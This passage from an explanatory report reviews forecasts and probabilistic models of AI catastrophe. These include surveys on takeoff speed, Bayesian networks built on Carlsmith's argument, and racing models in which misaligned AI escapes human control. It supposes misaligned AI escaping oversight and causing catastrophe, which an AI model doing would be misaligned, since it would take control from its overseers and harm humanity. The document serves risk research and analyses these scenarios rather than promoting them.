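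The superforecasters' answers to two extra questions show how much wording can matter. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans across most tasks, by 2070. If that happened, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for Carlsmith's scenario. However, the 2.4% estimate allows 130 more years for the catastrophe, and the questions define the technology differently.

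### Forecasts that assume faster progress

No survey appears to have asked for the chance of misalignment at different takeoff speeds. That includes surveys by AI Impacts, which has polled thousands of AI researchers, and by the forecasting site Metaculus. The closest published numbers concern AI-caused catastrophes of any kind.

The most useful forecasts come from a panel of AI experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's May and June 2026 survey, in which panellists estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and another for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best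 humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives the experts' figures without specifying a scenario. The table shows both sets of medians.

| Assumption about progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| None stated | 0.3% | 2% | |

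Dividing the figure that assumes rapid progress by the one with no stated assumption gives a correction factor for "rapid progress and catastrophe" of about 3.3 for 2030 and 2.5 for 2050. Unlike the ratios from Bates's survey and Carlsmith's reviewers, these factors come from asking people how the risk of catastrophe would change if progress were rapid.

The ratios don't isolate the effect of takeoff speed, though. The rapid scenario specifies how capable AI is by 2030, and more capable AI could be more dangerous however long it took to build. If the scenarios differed only in when dangerous AI arrived, the risk in the slow scenario should eventually reach the risk in the rapid one. The ratio of rapid-scenario risk to slow-scenario risk falls from 12.5 for 2030 to 5 for 2050, which is consistent with that. But the ratio is still 5 for 2100, so many panellists probably think either that a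 fast start has lasting effects or that, after a slow start, dangerous AI may not arrive this century.

Panellists' written explanations support one of the proposed links. Both optimists and pessimists said faster progress would increase the risk because society and policymakers would have less time to adapt. Their reasoning is more about society failing to respond than about misalignment, and the catastrophe they were forecasting could also come from people misusing AI. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything killed a tenth of the world's population.

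The size of the factor also depends on how likely rapid progress is. In an earlier survey, panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match. Their forecasts were 23% for rapid progress, 49% for moderate and 28% for slow. These shares are not the chances of each scenario happening, and the Forecasting Research Institute later revised its report because it had misdescribed them.

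If the shares are nevertheless close to the panel's probabilities, they allow a rough check. For the overall risk by 2050 to be 2%, the risk under moderate progress would have to be about 1.2%:

0.23 x 5% + 0.28 x 1% + 0.49 x 1.2% = 2%

The risk under moderate progress seems low, since it is barely higher than under slow progress. If it were 3%, halfway between the other two, the overall risk would be 2.9% and the factor would fall from 2.5 to 1.7. Medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other, so the correct factor for a typical panellist could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.5, or somewhat outside that range.

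It would also fall if panellists came to think rapid progress was more likely. Forecasters have a record of underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament did so, superforecasters most of all. In late 2025, the expert panel's median forecast was that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the survey closed.

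If the chance of rapid progress were 60% instead of 23%, and the risk within each scenario stayed the same, the overall risk by 2050 would rise from 2% to 3.4%. The correction factor would drop from 2.5 to about 1.5.

### From automated research to faster progress

The 2026 survey had no question about what would cause rapid progress. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about automated research directly in a small pilot study. Eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Tripling meant that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, counting gains from both computing power and better algorithms.

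The experts' median probability of faster progress was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The assumption therefore multiplied the experts' estimate by about 1.03 and the superforecasters' by about 2.25.

A stronger assumption had a larger effect on the experts' forecasts. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the forecasting experts put the probability of a tripling above 50%, at least 2.5 times their original estimate. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

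The pilot also asked about four extreme events, including disasters as bad as COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The experts gave each event a median chance above 18%, and the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold acceleration, although the superforecasters' remained very low. People can therefore disagree widely about how likely a disaster is and still roughly agree on the factor by which faster progress would multiply its probability.

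These answers connect automation to speed and speed to upheaval, but none concerns misalignment. A doubling of energy use might not be a disaster. The pilot was also very small, and some participants seem to have misunderstood what a threefold acceleration meant. METR treats the results as only suggestive.

### Questions about timing, speed and outcome

Other surveys have asked about when AGI arrives rather than how quickly it improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked in teams and earned rewards for accuracy and persuasive arguments. In a survey afterwards, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute, compares these estimates with the same people's earlier estimates of extinction caused by AI.

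The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI rose from 0.225% overall to 1% given AGI, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. These increases provide little evidence about dependence, because AGI may be close to a requirement for AI to cause extinction. If it were strictly required, the risk given AGI would exceed the overall risk simply because AGI might not arrive. An overall risk of 0.225% and a risk of 1% given AGI would then mean that AGI had a 22.5% chance of arriving in time.

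The two questions also differ in that the first asked about extinction caused by AI, while the second asked about human extinction without mentioning a cause. In the main tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% by 2100. Part of the apparent increase could therefore come from risks such as nuclear war or pandemics.

When the tournament teams discussed takeoff speed, some forecasters argued that a fast takeoff might give people only a few chances to align AI. Some also thought that humans would struggle to stay in control during one. But nobody asked the forecasters to quantify either link.

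A much older survey came close to doing so. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports answers collected from experts in 2012 and 2013. They gave a median 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass humans in most professions within two years of reaching human level. In a separate question, they gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would be an existential catastrophe.

The survey covered four groups of experts. The two more theoretical groups put the probability of a fast takeoff at 10% and 15%, and of a catastrophe at 18% and 24%. The two more technical groups both put a fast takeoff at 5%, and a catastrophe at 6% and 8%. Multiplying the two probabilities within each group and then averaging the products gives about 1.2 times the result of averaging each probability across groups and then multiplying. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, this only shows that people who think one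 event is more likely also tend to think the other is. The survey had no question about how a fast takeoff would change the chance of catastrophe.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change people's estimates of AI risk. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions, linked in simple networks. A study could use the same method with takeoff speed as one of the events and misalignment as the outcome.

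But even well-chosen questions may not resolve much of the disagreement. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. The sceptics started with a median 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the concerned group with 25%. After each participant had spent 25 to 100 hours on the project, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer to one of the questions they had identified would close the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

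AI forecasters could make it much cheaper to ask many such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses several leading AI models to update forecasts of catastrophic risk every week. It also has them estimate how the risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. Researchers could add a question about misalignment without recruiting a new panel.

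It isn't clear how far to trust the answers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but it puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. Such forecasts are hard to score because only one of the assumed situations can happen, so if takeoff is fast, nobody will learn whether a forecast for a slow takeoff was right.

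## Risk models that represent shared causes

A forecaster who follows Carlsmith's suggestion and adds the shared cause to the model can calculate its effects with a Bayesian network, a tool formalised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. People have since used such networks in medical diagnosis, fault detection and intelligence analysis, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Several researchers have built networks of AI risk, but most of these networks omit research automation.

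### From a chain to a graph

A Bayesian network is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a proposition, such as "takeoff is fast", and an arrow from one node to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of truth values of the nodes with arrows to it. The network represents a shared cause as a node with arrows to several others.

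The smallest causal graph for this question has research automation at the top, with arrows to takeoff speed, alignment verification and human response. Verification also affects misalignment and human response, so it needs arrows to both.

The earlier moderate-driver example can supply most of the numbers. Automation again has an even chance of being high or low.

| Event | If automation is high | If automation is low |
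|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast | 50% | 10% |
| Verification fails | 60% | 20% |
| Response fails, if verification fails | 80% | 50% |
| Response fails, if verification works | 55% | 25% |

Suppose also that systems are misaligned 60% of the time if verification fails and 10% of the time if it works. The marginals for fast takeoff, misalignment and a failed response are then 30%, 30% and 50%, as before. The chance of all three is:

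high automation: 0.5 x (0.6 x 0.6 x 0.8 + 0.4 x 0.1 x 0.55) = 15.5%

low automation: 0.1 x (0.2 x 0.6 x 0.5 + 0.8 x 0.1 x 0.25) = 0.8%

average: 8.2%

The correction factor is 1.8, up from 1.6 in the version without verification. Failed verification is a second shared cause, which links misalignment to a failed response even when the forecaster knows how much of the research is automated.

This graph needs eleven probabilities, compared with three for the chain rule. An arrow from takeoff speed to human response, to represent the lack of time, would add four more. Carlsmith's six numbers would not be enough to fill in the probability tables for such a graph, because they cover only the case where all the earlier premises hold. Jackson and colleagues say one of the main limits of Bayesian networks is the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts.

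In return, a network updates every node at once when new evidence arrives. If company records established that automation was high, the joint probability in this example would rise from 8.2% to 15.5% without anyone having to re-estimate each premise.

### Carlsmith's premises in software

In 2023, members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risks project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument on the Alignment Forum. Users set a slider for each of the six premises or use the numbers given by any of his reviewers. They can then weigh the result against broader considerations, such as how reliable past predictions of catastrophe have been. The model gives a risk of 9.15% for the median of the reviewers' answers.

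The model can also replace each probability with a range that reflects how much the reviewers disagreed. Widening the ranges around Carlsmith's own numbers lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean. For example, if two premises each have a probability of either 10% or 90%, and a forecaster can't tell which, their product could be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as for two premises at 50%. Someone who wants a single probability of catastrophe should use the mean, so the lower median doesn't show that catastrophe is less likely. If the modeller instead lists six problems that people must solve to survive, wider ranges raise the median risk.

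The mean does not change only because the model draws each premise's probability independently. If the two premises in the example were always both at 10% or both at 90%, the mean would be 41%. The model's creators acknowledge that the covariances are probably not zero, but they leave them out. The model therefore misses the effect that nearly doubled the average for Carlsmith's reviewers when each reviewer's answers were kept together.

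The model's premises don't include research automation or takeoff speed, and the article doesn't compare the result with a version in which the premises share a cause. Because the model has no node for speed, participants in a workshop on it had to average over very different worlds to estimate premise 4, serious damage from misaligned systems. These included worlds where warning shots had already led to a strong response and worlds where a misaligned system emerged too quickly for anyone to react. Sienicki and Sienicki raise a related concern, that using one multiplication for every route to catastrophe obscures differences between the mechanisms.

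### A larger map without numbers

The same project's earlier and much broader work, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, including how people might develop advanced AI, how fast it might improve, whether safety research would work, and how people might lose control. The map includes shared causes. For example, the difficulty of making AI more intelligent affects the number of breakthroughs still needed, the chance of an intelligence explosion and the speed of takeoff.

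*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes the part of the map that includes research automation. There, the loop from better AI to better AI research becomes explosive if three conditions hold: further improvements don't become steeply harder, intelligence has no ceiling just above the human level, and progress depends more on intelligence than on slow physical processes. In a second route, AI systems design better chips, which make it possible to run more AI researchers.

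Both routes affect takeoff speed. Takeoff speed and the separate misalignment modules then feed into the failure modes, which *Modeling Failure Modes of High Level Machine Intelligence* describes as the map's main outputs. The takeoff module has no output for alignment verification, so it represents only one of the three arrows from research automation in the small graph.

The map's nodes also differ from the premises used here. It measures takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy, which could lag far behind AI capabilities if organisations adopt AI slowly. Its loop begins only once very advanced AI exists, so it leaves out the partial automation already under way. Many of its arrows represent evidence rather than causation. For instance, short timelines suggest that few breakthroughs remain, but don't reduce that number. A map like this can help a forecaster update on news, but it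 can't always show what would happen if someone intervened.

The project planned to add probabilities from experts later. Without them, nobody can calculate a correction factor from the map.

### Automating the modelling

Building a map by hand is slow. Meyer's master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), describes AMTAIR, a prototype that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks. AMTAIR first extracts the claims and the links between them, which a person can check, and then adds probabilities. One of its main test cases is Carlsmith's report.

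The thesis considers the objection that real AI risks have complex correlations, which a Bayesian network misses if it lacks the right arrows. Meyer offers four answers:

- Add a node for the hidden common cause. The example is the culture of AI research, which might influence both progress in capabilities and investment in safety.
- Use a copula, a function that links several probabilities without changing any of the marginals.
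- Calculate the highest and lowest results that different correlations would allow.
- Build several models with different correlations and combine their results.

A model that explicitly represents shared causes suits research automation best, because the modeller has to explain why fast takeoff and misalignment are linked. A copula can reproduce a measured correlation, but nobody has measured the correlation between these two. Bounds, such as the Fréchet bounds, don't require a measured correlation but can be too wide to be useful.

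Meyer argues that a model with known flaws is often more useful than an informal attempt to capture every dependency. That is a reasonable defence of building networks, but Meyer's answer lists methods without calculating how much any would change Carlsmith's 5% estimate, and its example of a common cause is research culture rather than research automation.

### A network with a shared prerequisite

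One entrant in the Future Fund's essay contest, for which Bates ran his survey, built a Bayesian network with numbers. It gives a 1.7% chance that misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, and 6.5% by 2100. The network has no nodes for research automation or takeoff speed, but misaligned goals and escape from human control share two causes in it. These are that a workable design for AGI exists (65% likely by 2070) and that the people installing the AGI misunderstand the system they are putting it into (40% likely).

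With a workable design, misaligned goals and escape from control each have an 80% chance if people misunderstand the system and a 60% chance if they understand it. Without one, neither can happen. Each therefore has an overall probability of 44%, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 19.5%. The network's joint probability for both is 30.7%, so the correction factor is about 1.6.

Nearly all of that correction comes from whether a workable design exists. Among worlds where one does, the factor is only 1.02, because misunderstanding the system changes each probability by just 20 percentage points. A network can therefore produce a sizeable correction just because several premises can be true only if AGI exists. Anyone using a network to study research automation should check how much of the correction remains when they assume AGI exists.

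The network also contains a link that lowers the risk. The chance that people want to build and use an AGI falls from 80% to 1% if they can see that it has misaligned goals and would escape their control, but stays at 80% if they can't. These numbers are the entrant's own guesses, but they show why verification deserves its own node, because it determines whether people respond to the danger.

### A race between alignment and catastrophe

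Bates, whose survey showed how much combining different people's answers can matter, later built a model that tracks when events happen. An AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't in Carlsmith's chain, but in Bates's model the catastrophe has to happen before people solve alignment and before another disaster, such as a nuclear war, makes it irrelevant.

He kept each step's probability at its survey average and drew the dates at random from the respondents' answers thousands of times. His original method gave a 9.8% risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Letting the events occur in any order lowered the estimate to 6.7%.

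The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only the medians, alignment is always solved a few years after the catastrophe. The simulations also include the answers of the respondents, about a fifth of the total, who expected alignment to be solved first.

Adding realistic structure can therefore lower an estimate as well as raise it. Part of the fall of about a third came from probability moving to other disasters, so the total risk of disaster fell by less. Bates also assumed that people would solve alignment in a single step that removed the risk entirely, which he suspected was too simple.

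He compares a model with dates to one without, which doesn't test whether fast takeoff and misalignment are independent. Research automation isn't a node either, but a race between alignment and catastrophe is a natural way to include it. Suppose the two have the same constant chance of arriving each year. Alignment then comes first half the time. If automation doubles the rate for alignment but triples it for catastrophe, alignment comes first 40% of the time. If both rates triple, the chance stays at 50%, although both tend to arrive sooner.

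Bates's results suggest that the risk depends on how much time there is to solve alignment. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in his model. The benefit of including dates was also much smaller for people who expected a catastrophe soon, since that left less time to solve alignment first.

### Speed and danger in one model

Jackson and colleagues report that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Takeoff models such as the AI Futures Model represent automated research in detail, but they forecast capabilities, not misalignment. The recent model closest to the small graph comes from economics. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

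In this model, more capable AI speeds up research and raises the monthly chance of catastrophe, which Gan interprets as misalignment. With the same computing power, research runs ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. Part of the danger comes from using capable systems, and part from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

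In an AI Futures Project scenario, three racing companies are assumed to complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. With a common limit on the computing power they devote to research, the calculated takeoff time rises to 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. These results depend on those two assumptions and on several other illustrative inputs.

If racing and a common limit were equally likely, the average risk would be about 40%, and the correction factor for "racing and catastrophe" would be 1.9. If racing had a 90% chance, the factor would be 1.1. Only the companies' behaviour differs between racing and the common limit, and research automation works the same way in both. These factors therefore measure the link between pace and catastrophe when competition is their shared cause.

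Under the model's equations, if AI's help with research stayed at its starting level, the racing companies would need about 30 months instead of 18. Safety researchers would gain a year, but people would be exposed for longer to systems that were already dangerous. Gan points out that slowing down can raise or lower total risk, depending on which effect is larger.

In the main version of the model, safety knowledge grows at a constant rate, however capable AI becomes. The equations allow AI to speed up safety research too, but the chosen parameter values exclude this effect. The link between speed and danger is therefore stronger than it would be if the model assumed that automated alignment research works well.
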